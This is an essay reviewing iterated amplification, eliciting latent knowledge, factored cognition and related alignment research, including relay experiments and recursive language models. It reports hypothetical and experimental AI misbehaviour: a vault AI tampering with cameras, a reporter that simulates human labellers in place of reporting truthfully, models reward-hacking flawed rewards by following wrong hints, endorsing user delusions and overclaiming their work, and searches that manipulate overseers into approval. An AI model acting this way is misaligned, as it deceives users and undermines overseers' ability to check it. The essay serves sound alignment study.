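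Ordinary amplification could skip z and let its nodes read D directly, but any question that depends on the whole of D would then need a subtree about as large as D. With a billion examples, a thousand such questions would take a trillion readings. Searching for z means doing most of that work once. This mainly widens the range of questions that a tree can answer in a reasonable time. It doesn't make the tree more trustworthy, and it requires slightly more of the tree, which now needs a good prior as well as good answers.

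### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines what can go wrong when a network is trained to answer questions about what it has learned, which might seem a simpler approach. Its example is a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the AI correctly predicts the video in such a case, its computation must take the tampering into account. The problem of getting the AI to report such facts is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

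The natural approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

Two different reporters would pass this training. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls them the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. *ELK Proposal* explains that the simulator gets every training question right because it reproduces the process that generated the labels. When the camera shows a convincing fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

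Extra cameras and more attentive labellers would make the two disagree less often. Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend such precautions but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan could fool whatever sensors are installed. They want a training method that works even in the worst case.

One group of proposals would penalise reporters that simulate human judgement. The test is whether a reporter's machinery helps to predict people on other tasks, as it should if it contains a model of human judgement. The Alignment Research Center replied in *ELK prize results* that a scrambled simulator could give the same answers while being little help with those predictions. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, the scrambled simulator would still be simpler and faster than the honest reporter, so preferring simple models would not help either.

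In imitative generalisation, a candidate z scores well only if it helps people predict answers that engineers already have, so the method does not rely on the network's own account of what it has learned. A reassuring explanation with no predictive value scores badly. This is an advantage over training a model to give explanations that sound right, because that training does not tie the explanations to the predictions.

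But the proposal can still fail in the vault example. If D contains only camera footage, a z that describes complicated machinery for computing the next image could predict every frame without showing where the diamond is. Only the prior would favour a z that describes thieves and diamonds. A comment under *Notes on learning the prior*, a later analysis of the idea, discusses two alternative conditions. One is that "something like ELK works" and that engineers can restrict the model to acting on the human-readable knowledge. So the proposal may need a solution to ELK more than it provides one.

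### Unreadable, misleading or uncompetitive

People may be unable to use some kinds of knowledge in written form. Barnes gives the example of a blind person labelling photos from text instructions, who would have to work through each image pixel by pixel. Sighted people could use diagrams, but she sees no equivalent aid for a subject like protein folding.

Barnes's alternative is to let z be a neural network with written labels on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could run the network and read off which features it detects without understanding how it detects them. A label might be wrong and still fit the old photos, as when a snow detector is labelled a "husky detector". But someone who saw that snow alone could set off the detector would find the label implausible, and the prior term would count against it. Barnes admits that nobody knows which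 annotations would let a person use everything in a large network, or judge whether it is plausible.

Yoshua Bengio describes a related idea in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. His model would reason with variables that each get their meaning from a piece of text. Language can express so many properties that engineers could give examples for only some variables and would rely on generalisation for the rest. Asking whether an unchecked variable matches its description is much like asking whether a reporter is honest.

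Even a readable z could be misleading. People are poor at assigning probabilities to fairly simple statements, and a long z has many claims that interact. Defenders reply that people only have to judge whether a change makes z more or less plausible, and that amplification can help them do so. If the amplified group decided that the network's own prior was better, it could adopt that one. This means the group has no better prior available, but its prior may still not be good enough. An automated search can also exploit any weakness in people's judgement. If one in a million false z's seemed very plausible to readers, a search through 100 million false z's would find about a hundred of them.

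Christiano took the objection about competitiveness most seriously. His original post conceded that finding z might be much harder than fitting a network to D. Ordinary training uses a gradient to find which small changes will help, and text has no gradient. He suggested that people could propose candidates and a network could learn to imitate their proposals, which would narrow the search. He also conceded that someone who reads a few pages of notes will forecast worse than someone who has practised on D for years, which is why he wanted amplification.

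In the discussion under the post, he became more doubtful. He wrote that a competitive z seems to have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", and that the proposal might in some sense only restate the original problem. If so, the problem would have to be solved mostly by methods for understanding a network's weights, and searching for readable notes adds little.

### An experiment with readable prompts

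A recent experiment with language models is relevant to two of these objections. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Caleb Biddulph and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning, which stores what a model learns in its weights, with GEPA, which stores it in written instructions. In GEPA, one language model attempts a task under some initial instructions, and a reward function scores the attempts. A second language model reads the attempts and their scores, then proposes better instructions. The process repeats, keeping the best instructions.

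The researchers built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following it. The second rewarded the model for endorsing the delusions of users who had trusted AI advice before, but not those of sceptical users. The third rewarded confident claims about the model's own work, whether or not the work was good.

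A significant majority of the instructions that produced frequent cheating also described it. Models that learned to cheat at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When a language model deleted the instructions that described cheating, cheating generally fell and performance on the real goal improved. People can therefore read and edit at least some of what a system learns if the system has to learn it in words.

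But in two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, which is the shortfall Christiano feared. Giving GEPA examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap.

Some edited instructions still caused cheating in ways that were easy to miss. One told the model to use jargon like "Quantum" and "RFID", which looks like advice on style, but it tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. The researchers think a careful human reader could probably catch such instructions. That seems likely when there is only a page to read, but much less likely when there is a whole library.

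The experiment differs from imitative generalisation in important ways. A language model followed the instructions, whereas in the proposal people read z, and the score did not include a human prior. The instructions also described how to behave, while z is supposed to hold facts about the world. A commenter on the post by Biddulph and colleagues saw "big similarities" between the two. The commenter called imitative generalisation theoretically promising but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on it.

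## Whether thinking can be split into explicit steps

If the people in a tree had readable notes on everything a network has learned, they would still have to reason from those notes, and each of them has only a few minutes or a day. According to the factored cognition hypothesis, that can be enough time. Goldhaber and Evans give a loose version of the hypothesis in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*: people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained sub-tasks that are easier than the original and that a person can interpret. A sub-task is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing what it is for. For example, someone working on one piece of a hard physics problem need not know that the problem is about physics.

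Splitting thinking into explicit steps requires more than ordinary division of labour. Engineers who design a battery for an electric car know that it is for a car, and they can use that knowledge when an instruction is unclear.

### Making deliberation explicit

*Factored Cognition*, the page that introduces the non-profit Ought's project, starts from what a person can find out in 15 minutes with a computer. Someone who has never studied physics couldn't answer a question about supersymmetry in that time. Ought set out to learn which questions would still be out of reach for a tree of people who each have 15 minutes and can ask 100 fast copies of themselves for help.

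Ought's May 2018 talk *Factored Cognition* describes how to split thinking into explicit steps. Each question gets a workspace, where one person can write notes, ask sub-questions or reply. A different person answers each sub-question in a separate workspace, and sees only that question and the replies to any further questions they ask. If everyone has at most about 15 minutes, nobody can build up much understanding that isn't written down. Whatever carries over from one step to the next is on the page, where another person can check it and a model can learn to imitate it.

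Ought accepts that splitting thinking into explicit steps changes how people think. The aim is to record reasoning that people would endorse, and they may not endorse their everyday thinking. A bad result would then have to come from a series of steps, each of which people had approved. Ought says this is far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than training a system only on its results.

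Such a tree can run any algorithm, because people with notes and sub-questions can carry out the steps of any computer program. If the tree can't solve a problem, it is because nobody working in short sessions could come up with a program that solves it.

Ought uses an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook as a hard case. By that point, a student has solved many easier exercises and picked up concepts and habits from them. People who work for only 15 minutes each don't have this background, so the tree needs a written substitute for it. Ought was not sure how to provide one, but one idea was to have people translate the relevant parts of the textbook into precise statements, so that others could later ask whether one statement implies another.

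### What each node sees and passes on

Translating the textbook in advance is a form of preprocessing, in which some nodes prepare material before others need it. Nodes can also work in a chain (iteration) or pass sub-questions to other nodes (recursion).

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* expresses a chain of three people as

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

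Here x is the question and H is a person with 15 minutes. The innermost H works first, with blank notes and two turns still to come. The next person gets the question and those notes, and the last one answers.

In recursion, a person who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 might ask one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019, without having to tell either copy about the other. The copies reply with 1,505,700 and 255,969, which the person adds to get 1,761,669.

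| | What a node sees | What it passes on | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Part of the source material, perhaps before anyone has asked the question | Summaries, definitions or an index | Details that only the later question makes important |
| Iteration | The whole question and the notes so far | Revised notes | Anything the node understood but did not write down |
| Recursion | One sub-question and the replies to its own | An answer to the node that asked | Context that the parent or another branch has |

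With real people, recursion tends to bring in iteration. Someone who asks a sub-question has to wait for the reply, and if they keep thinking while they wait, they get more than their 15 minutes. Ought prefers to have a new worker take over the workspace when the reply arrives. This loses whatever the first worker had in mind, which Ought considers probably acceptable as long as workers can leave notes.

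### Handing over unfinished work

Reading earlier notes leaves less time for new work. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's critique, one commenter imagined a series of scientists who each spend a week digesting everything found so far and vanish before adding anything. A node that lives seven days and needs two to catch up has five left for new work, but if catching up takes all seven, adding more nodes doesn't help.

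Catching up also tends to take longer as the work goes on. Suppose that each day of new work adds a tenth of a day to the next scientist's reading (an invented figure). The first scientist has five productive days. The second needs 2.5 days to catch up and has 4.5 left, the third has 4.05, and so on, each with 90% as much time as the one before. The entire infinite chain then does

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50

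days of new work. One scientist with 52 days, two for reading and fifty for work, could do as much alone.

The chain can get further if some members shorten the notes. A reader of Goldhaber and Evans's write-up suggested giving one participant in every few only this job. Christiano's answer is to spread the knowledge over many nodes, so that no single node has to read all of it.

The commenter doubted that splitting thinking into explicit steps would work for the problems people care about most. The simplex algorithm, a standard optimisation method, keeps everything it needs in one table of numbers, so one person can do a step and pass the table to the next. Other searches depend on a long record of what someone has tried and what each attempt suggested about the remaining options. If a discovery in one branch changes which options look promising in another, the branches need to share information,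 but nodes in a simple tree exchange it only with their parents and children.

Christiano replied that a node can get the same effect by rerunning the entire other branch as a sub-question. This is extremely wasteful, but he never meant the tree to be efficient, since distillation replaces most of it with a trained model.

This is a good reply to the complaint that the tree would be slow, provided that the model can replace whole branches. In a tree with ten billion questions, a model that could answer 90% of them individually would still leave a billion for people. The reply also doesn't address whether a person who sees one small piece of a large search can do anything useful with it, which Christiano called an open question.

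### The relativity textbook

Yudkowsky's example is a textbook on relativity written by people who don't know calculus and each live for one day. A day is too short to learn calculus and use it to explain curved spacetime. If the group succeeded anyway, its members might be working like transistors, each following a simple rule without understanding the result. The commenter quoted above argued that their good intentions would hardly matter then, because the result would depend on how someone had arranged the rules.

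Christiano replies that anything people can formalise, they can also distribute. For example, suppose a node has to differentiate x² sin x and finds this rule in the shared memory: multiply the derivative of the first part by the second part, then add the first part times the derivative of the second. It asks two copies for the missing derivatives. They look them up in a table and reply 2x and cos x, so the node answers 2x sin x + x² cos x. None of the three needs to know what a derivative is. Christiano thinks intuition about a formal subject is mainly a fast way to reach conclusions that people could reach slowly by following the written rules, and that distillation can supply that speed.

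This shows how people who don't know calculus could use it once someone has written down the rules. It is less convincing about inventing calculus, because there are no rules to follow yet. Writing a textbook also requires choosing an order of topics and explanations that a student can follow, and nobody has a formal rule for doing that. It is also harder to notice that a hypothesis contains a search with goals of its own if nobody understands what the symbols are doing.

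### Ramanujan's intuition

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could give answers without visible steps. In an interview quoted in *Intuition*, a post from a series on factored cognition, the AI researcher Rohin Shah uses him as the hard case for splitting thinking into steps. When asked how he had solved a problem, Ramanujan said that the answer should be a continued fraction, and that he had asked himself which one and it came to him. No part of this account could be given to an assistant as a sub-question.

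*Intuition* treats this as an extreme case of something ordinary. People catch balls and know that 8 × 5 is 40 without seeing how their brains do it. The post calls such abilities primitives because, from the inside, they have no parts. An expert's primitives come from talent and long experience. If a primitive takes 10,000 hours to acquire, 40,000 people spending 15 minutes each would not acquire it, even though their total time is the same. Putting an expert in every node gives the tree a good stock of primitives at the start but no way to add many more.

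Christiano would replace the flash of insight with a search in which some nodes generate a huge number of candidate answers and others check them. The puzzle in the usual version of the Ramanujan story shows how this works. A street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The task is to find the house for which the numbers to its left have the same sum as the numbers to its right.

For house m on a street of n houses, the two totals are equal exactly when

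m² = n(n + 1) / 2

There are 451 possible values of n, and each takes one small calculation. Only n = 288 gives a perfect square, 41,616, so m is 204. People who know only arithmetic can find the house this way, but the 451 checks don't solve the problem for streets of every length, as a continued fraction does.

Larger searches need more levels. If each node has 100 helpers, five levels reach 100⁵, or ten billion, candidates. Iterated amplification could handle such a search with a few extra rounds of training, if the model can learn to produce the result directly. The model can also gain new primitives through distillation, which the people in the tree can't, though distillation can only speed up what the tree can already do slowly. The argument in *Intuition* is therefore more damaging to HCH than to the trained system.

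A search also needs a reliable way to recognise the right answer. For the houses, a line of arithmetic is enough. For a research plan, the search may turn up a wrong candidate that fools the people checking it, the same risk as in the search for z. Christiano therefore thinks the most important question is whether secure checking can itself be split into small steps. A critic who had worked in several large organisations doubted that it can be for much real work. He argued that people who can't tell an expert from a prestigious fake also can't tell who could, so passing the question to someone else doesn't help.

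### What a reset throws away

Wei Dai objects that when people learn from a good argument or explanation, their minds change in ways they may be unable to put into words. A system that resets the person every ten minutes, or every day, loses any of these changes that the person didn't write down. Wei Dai thinks that in many cases such a system would fail to reproduce what one mind would do over a longer period.

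He expects this to matter most when the aim is to follow a person's natural course of thought rather than to score well on something measurable. A proof is correct however the tree found it. But if someone spends a year thinking about how much animals matter, their conclusion may depend on a hundred conversations that each shifted their sense of what is important. A new reader with a page of notes from each conversation might reach a different conclusion.

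Search doesn't help here, because there is no independent test for the right conclusion. Formalisation would help only if the person could state what had changed. Christiano answers that an AI doesn't need to reach the conclusions a person would reach on reflection, if it is competent and leaves people in control while they reflect for themselves. This may be a good reply about what the AI is for, but it doesn't refute Wei Dai's claim about thinking.

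### Programming in relay

Goldhaber and Evans describe a game that Ought ran from September to November 2018 to test handovers. Programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved with code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

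The game's 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for a total of 48 hours over 288 turns, or about seven turns and 72 minutes per problem. Many problems therefore got no more time than a single programmer might have needed, and only 25 had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on such problems, and they note that they made no rigorous comparison.

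The longest chain is more worrying. Forty-one players spent nearly seven hours on one problem and failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code. The mistake was still there at the end because each player had only ten minutes, which was too short to understand the program and find it.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Debugging was hard to split this way because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

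The critic from the large organisations thought the experiment confirmed what any company could have shown. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, supposedly often the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. He argued that people rarely find clean ways to split a new problem, even when everyone means well. Production lines work because someone has already found a good split. An alignment plan built on factored cognition needs good splits almost everywhere. If a plan had 100 parts and each had a 99% chance of splitting well, the chance that all of them would is only about 37%.

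An engineer supported him with an example from product design. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip showed that the team had misunderstood what customers needed. The people on his teams of ten had to explain things to one another constantly, and he thought that 100 people with a tenth of the time each would have wrecked the project.

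The relay result did not surprise one researcher who was optimistic about factored cognition. Before anyone had played, he predicted that a problem one person could solve in five hours would take the relay more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours of work by 1,500 players. For 45-minute problems, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the earlier work and just solve the problem. He remained hopeful because AI developers could put a great deal of effort into one good procedure for splitting work, and every copy of the model could then use it, whereas each new volunteer had to learn how to play.

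The critic accepted this point but replied that if so much depends on a good procedure, researchers should be testing procedures on people now. He credited Ought with doing some of this. I think the relay game is weak evidence against trees anyway, since its players worked in a chain and saw the entire problem.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's later experiments arranged the steps in trees. In Ought (2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If any step looked weak, the procedure rejected the whole claim.

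The analysis covers 49 claims, 25 of them false, and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With quotes, the procedure classified 65% of claims correctly. With a layer of smaller claims between the main claim and the quotes, it classified 69% correctly, accepting ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones.

These figures are inflated, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the results. The same method gives 55% for the judges who were only guessing. Under another rule, the deepest arguments also scored 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not show that the extra layer made a real difference.

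The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats", which sounded convincing, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, and no short quote could convey it. Ought also imagined a review that spends two paragraphs describing a film's scenes to show how unconventional it is, without saying so. Ought hoped larger trees would handle such cases but had not tested this.

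Summarising books poses a similar problem. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to summarise short passages of a novel, then to summarise the summaries, until one text covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book. The results were sensible, and for about 5% of books they were as good as summaries written by people. But an early summary may drop a detail from chapter two that only becomes important in chapter thirty. The researchers also decided in advance how to split the task, so the models did not have to work that out.

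### Models that call themselves

Recent language models can choose how to split a task. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a long document stays outside the model, in an environment where the model can run code. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes how the model reads fragments, calls itself on sub-questions and adds the results to a growing record. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a formal version in which each call has access only to its own piece of text and returns only an answer to the call that made it. This is close to Ought's workspace, with a model in place of the person.

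The clearest gains are on questions that require combining information from throughout a long text. A model that reads everything in one pass gets worse at this as the text grows. *State Representation and Termination* reports that on OOLONG, a benchmark of such questions, the recursive method still did well at a million tokens (word fragments), while single-pass models had declined substantially.

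Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced the method with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of self-calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning but reduced it on simple retrieval, where the model only had to find one fact in a long text. A second level of calls also reduced accuracy, and in one example running time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Wang describes the models as overthinking. Finding one fact takes little more than one careful reading, and each further call is another chance to introduce an error.

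Iterated amplification relies on deep trees, but it distils after each level instead of stacking untrained ones, so the loss at the second level is less damaging than it first appears. Each round needs a gain from one level, which Wang found on some tasks. But Wang did not train a new model on the improved answers, so the experiment can't show whether a second round would gain as much.

These tests also measure reading more than insight, because the text contains the answer and the model has to collect and combine the pieces. The parent keeps its growing record throughout, whereas the relay players had to hand their work to strangers. A model that does well on OOLONG might still be unable to split the invention of calculus into explicit steps.

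Repetition can help even when nobody can read the steps. The Tiny Recursive Model, which *State Representation and Termination* also discusses, repeatedly refines a hidden state and then updates its answer. With only seven million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, ahead of models orders of magnitude larger. Its intermediate steps are lists of numbers, so a person could not check them or take over halfway.

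## How amplified reasoning differs from a faster or more capable AI

Extra steps can improve an answer even when nobody can read them, so it isn't obvious what amplification gains by routing them through people. Suppose a tree of a million nodes recommends closing a bridge. One engineer with enough time, a model on faster chips, or a network trained only on which bridges later failed might have reached the same conclusion.

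| | What runs | What the process selects for | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with more time | One mind that keeps its memories | Whatever the person is trying to achieve | Notes, and the person's own explanation |
| A faster model, or more copies | The same network, sooner or many times | Whatever its training rewarded | Its outputs |
| An outcome-trained model | A network with weights tuned to get results | The measured result | Its outputs, and any reasoning it writes down |
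| The amplified group | Many short tasks, joined by messages | The person's judgement at each step | Every question and reply |
| The distilled model | One network, without the tree | Agreement with the group, or its approval | Its outputs, and trees that engineers rerun on a sample of questions |

### One person with more time

Rohin Shah imagines amplification without any training. A[0] is the answer he would give after a day's thought, and each round doubles the time, so A[t] is his answer after 2ᵗ days. At first, a colleague who knows more about Wikipedia's culture will answer questions about it better than he does. Shah guesses that 13 rounds would be enough to catch up with the colleague on any question, because 2¹³ days is more than 22 years, roughly as long as the colleague has been alive.

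A tree is supposed to get the same benefit from many people at once. For example, someone choosing where to buy a house might have 300 cities to consider, with 30 neighbourhoods in each and 30 features to check per neighbourhood (the figures are invented). At ten minutes each, those 270,000 checks would take one person about 22 years of full-time work. A tree can give every check to a different copy of the buyer, have other copies combine the results for each neighbourhood, and then compare the 9,000 neighbourhoods in pairs, which takes 14 rounds.

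House-hunting suits a tree unusually well, because the crime rate in one neighbourhood doesn't depend on the parks in another. But a buyer who spent 22 years on it might also discover that she doesn't want to live in a city. No single check would reveal this, and the tree would miss it unless some node addressed whether she wanted to live in one.

One critic saw no reason to expect HCH to resemble a person thinking for a long time. A defender answered that the comparison holds only if all goes well. He added that it assumes the long-lived thinker stays aligned, which isn't guaranteed for HCH's tree or for a person who somehow lived for 10,000 years. Shah treats the comparison as an aid to intuition. He thinks the argument for safety depends only on the claim that a large enough team of non-experts can match an expert. For example, a huge number of copies of a business owner could draft a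 contract as well as an owner who already knows contract law.

### The same model, faster or in more copies

A model that runs ten times faster gives the same answer in a tenth of the time, so if it couldn't compare salt with sugar before, it still can't.

More copies help if they make different mistakes. If each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and the copies err independently, a majority vote of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is wrong about 98% of the time. Copies of one network also tend to share their mistakes, so voting improves on 60% accuracy by less than the first example suggests. Amplification instead gives the copies different questions, and distillation then changes the network's weights, which stay the same when the network is only copied or run faster.

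A sceptic of iterated amplification asked why speed wouldn't be enough. An AI could learn to imitate the papers of the best 100 or 1,000 researchers, then produce their future papers far faster than they could. This plan needs very good imitation, and Yudkowsky argues that exact imitation generally demands more than superior ability, in a critique that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published with Christiano's replies. Beating the Go master Shusaku is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Christiano agreed. A model that could stand in for those researchers would probably already be more capable than they are, and whoever ran it would need some other reason to trust it.

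### Only the training target is explicit

If a model can learn to answer like a team of 2¹³ copies of Shah by studying the team's answers, it could presumably learn to answer like his colleague by studying hers. Shah accepts this but expects it to take more resources. Engineers can improve a model with better training answers or with more of them, and he thinks alternating between the two is much more efficient than relying on quantity.

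In this account, the tree only supplies better training answers, and the model may reach them by different reasoning. Suppose the amplified group recommends closing a set of bridges because their sensors have raised alarms, and most of those bridges also happen to be old. A model trained on the group's answers could learn to recommend closing bridges because they are old. The group's written record would still describe the group's reasoning accurately, but anyone who took it as a record of the model's reasoning would be misled. Rerunning the tree on a random sample of bridges would show how often the model and the group agree, but not why.

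Christiano doesn't think people need a theory of every part they use. He gave Wei Dai the example of a toaster built by an engineer who is less capable than Christiano in every respect. Christiano watches the engineer build it, sees no tricks, and checks that it toasts bread. He then has good reason to use it, even without a philosophical or mathematical understanding of how the engineer designed it.

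Wei Dai replied that people trust toasters and textbooks because long experience shows that using them doesn't derail anyone's thinking. A textbook might contain subtle mistakes, but nobody today could exploit them, whereas a hostile superintelligence might. The toaster example also depends on the buyer being more capable than the builder. Likewise, in every round of iterated amplification, the amplified group must understand more than the model it is training.

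### A slow search and a fast network

AlphaGo Zero is a working example of the amplification loop because its slow search trains a fast network. According to *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the program learns a function p that suggests moves and a function v that predicts who will win. The search uses both functions and runs for 1,600 steps before each move. The search gets stronger as p improves, so the target that p is trained to match keeps changing.

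Christiano finds this promising because training settles on a fixed point of the improvement step. If engineers had a step that made a model smarter without changing its aims, the same algorithm might produce a very capable model with those aims. He proposes "think longer" as that step rather than the Go search, because he thinks using the search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment.

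People usually measure a Go program only by how often it wins, which mixes up its skill and its aim. AlexMennen (2018) separates the two in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. A program that tries to win but loses to moderately good players is aligned but weak. A program that rates positions with an arbitrary function v could be skilled but misaligned, expertly steering games towards positions that v rates highly, whether or not they win.

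AlphaGo Zero can do this when v overrates a bad position, because the search then favors moves that lead to it. But later play shows that v's predictions were wrong, and training corrects them. The search therefore improves both skill and aim. Training p to copy the search loses a little of each, but less than the search adds, which is why the program works.

The analogy between AlphaGo Zero and amplification breaks down because they differ in what corrects the system. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, noted that every game of Go has a winner, even if both players move at random. A simulated discussion between people may not have such a definite result. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

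Yudkowsky makes the same point with a network that chooses somewhat better Go moves when it runs for more iterations, up to a limit. Engineers could train a second network to jump to the state that the first reaches after 100 iterations, and continue from there. This procedure wouldn't get past the first network's limit, because the system has no outside score for which moves are better. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to converge on good enough answers eventually.

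### Training on results

A developer could also drop the group and reward a model for its results. Yudkowsky objects that this runs into what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. An engineer can test a program for solving Rubik's Cubes by running it and counting its moves, but the test won't rule out the program also doing something else, such as switching the computer's memory in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals. Rewarding a program for solving the cube is much easier than rewarding it for solving the cube and doing nothing harmful on the side.

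An exact imitation of a person would avoid this, because its outputs would have only the properties of the person's outputs. Yudkowsky considered exact imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's proposal. Christiano replied that he didn't expect it to be feasible and wasn't relying on it. He plans to have a smarter overseer, which can see some of the weaker model's computation, recognise when an action serves a harmful side purpose. Other techniques would look for situations where the model is likely to behave badly. He regards both as hard problems, and said that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him his approach was doomed.

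A model distilled by approval and a model trained on results may be the same kind of network, trained by the same kind of algorithm, but they differ in who gives the reward and how much that evaluator can see.

This supervision may take a lot of time and computation. Ofer, a commenter on the AlphaGo Zero post, guessed how much longer a company would need to build an aligned general AI by iterated amplification than to build one without that constraint. He gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times and 60% for at most a hundred times. He assumed a narrow version of the method, in which distillation uses only supervised learning that people have made safe. Christiano has said that even a tenfold slowdown in computation would almost certainly doom a method.

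### People who follow steps they do not understand

Yudkowsky also doubts that a group of well-meaning people must produce a well-meaning result. He uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which someone who knows only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the characters. Searle argued that because the person doesn't understand Chinese, the room doesn't either. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, so the person can't control what the room says, such as what it orders from a Chinese restaurant.

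He calls the tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" of people who live for one day and pass along references to one another, none of whom sees the whole task. His test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. If people who had only just learned algebra could somehow carry it out together, none of them could tell whether it served a good or bad purpose. Letting them break the rules when something seemed wrong wouldn't help, because nothing would seem wrong to them.

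He says the trouble might start if the group ran something like a genetic algorithm, which generates many variations and keeps the ones the members approve of most. If the algorithm became much smarter than people with a day to think, he expects it would find outputs that manipulate them into approving.

Christiano replies that he never relied on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimisation, and repeat. He accepts that well-meaning people can carry out a search with bad aims, in which case the plan would have failed.

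The two therefore agree about what would go wrong but disagree about whether people can avoid it. Christiano said they disagreed about whether cognitive work can be split up, and proposed settling the question with experiments on simple tasks. His answer to the Ramanujan problem is a huge search in which people check the candidates, and this comes close to the same danger. If the checkers judge a research plan by their impression of it, the tree is searching for plans that impress them, which is close to what the genetic algorithm does.

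### Learning and deliberation

The researcher Jessica Taylor thinks the proposal combines two kinds of thinking that need different treatment. Learning improves through feedback, as when a network recognises objects better after people correct it. Deliberation is reasoning over time, and her example is philosophy, which nobody has the feedback to teach. People can rate a philosophical argument, but they need a philosophical method of their own to do so, which leaves the origin of that method unexplained. She compares learning to an investor who looks for signs that a project will succeed, and deliberation to the entrepreneur who has to reason about the project itself.

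Taylor was writing about ALBA, an earlier version of Christiano's scheme. ALBA was a proposal for aligning systems that learn, but its amplification step was about people deliberating. She suspected this mismatch caused much of the difficulty in analysing ALBA formally.

Christiano answered that learning alone can produce a complete AI, as evolution shows, and that engineers could later add other components, such as search, to his scheme. This supports his choice to start with learning, but it is a weaker defense of the philosophy example, because a model trained on the conclusions of a long deliberation gets feedback only on how well it matches them, not on whether they are right.

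### Universality

To supervise a model safely, the group should know whatever the model knows. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to make this idea precise by defining "ascription universality". He thinks the alignment of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH has this property.

Let A be a question-answering system, such as the amplified group, and let C be the computation that A has to judge. We can find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from its behavior. For instance, someone might watch a chess program's moves and conclude that it treats a pawn as worth three tempi, or turns.

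Write 𝔼¹ for A's beliefs, 𝔼² for C's beliefs, and 𝔼 for the beliefs of whoever is comparing them. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every simple enough fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Say the group expects 30 of a city's bridges to need repair and the model expects 50. An engineer for whom the group's beliefs dominate will expect about 30 after hearing both figures. The group can earn this trust only by already having taken into account anything useful behind the model's 50.

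A family of systems is universal if, for every computation C, the system A assigned to C dominates every belief that one could reasonably ascribe to C. No fixed system could do this for computations of every size, so A may grow with C. Christiano is most interested in the case where A needs only slightly more power than C.

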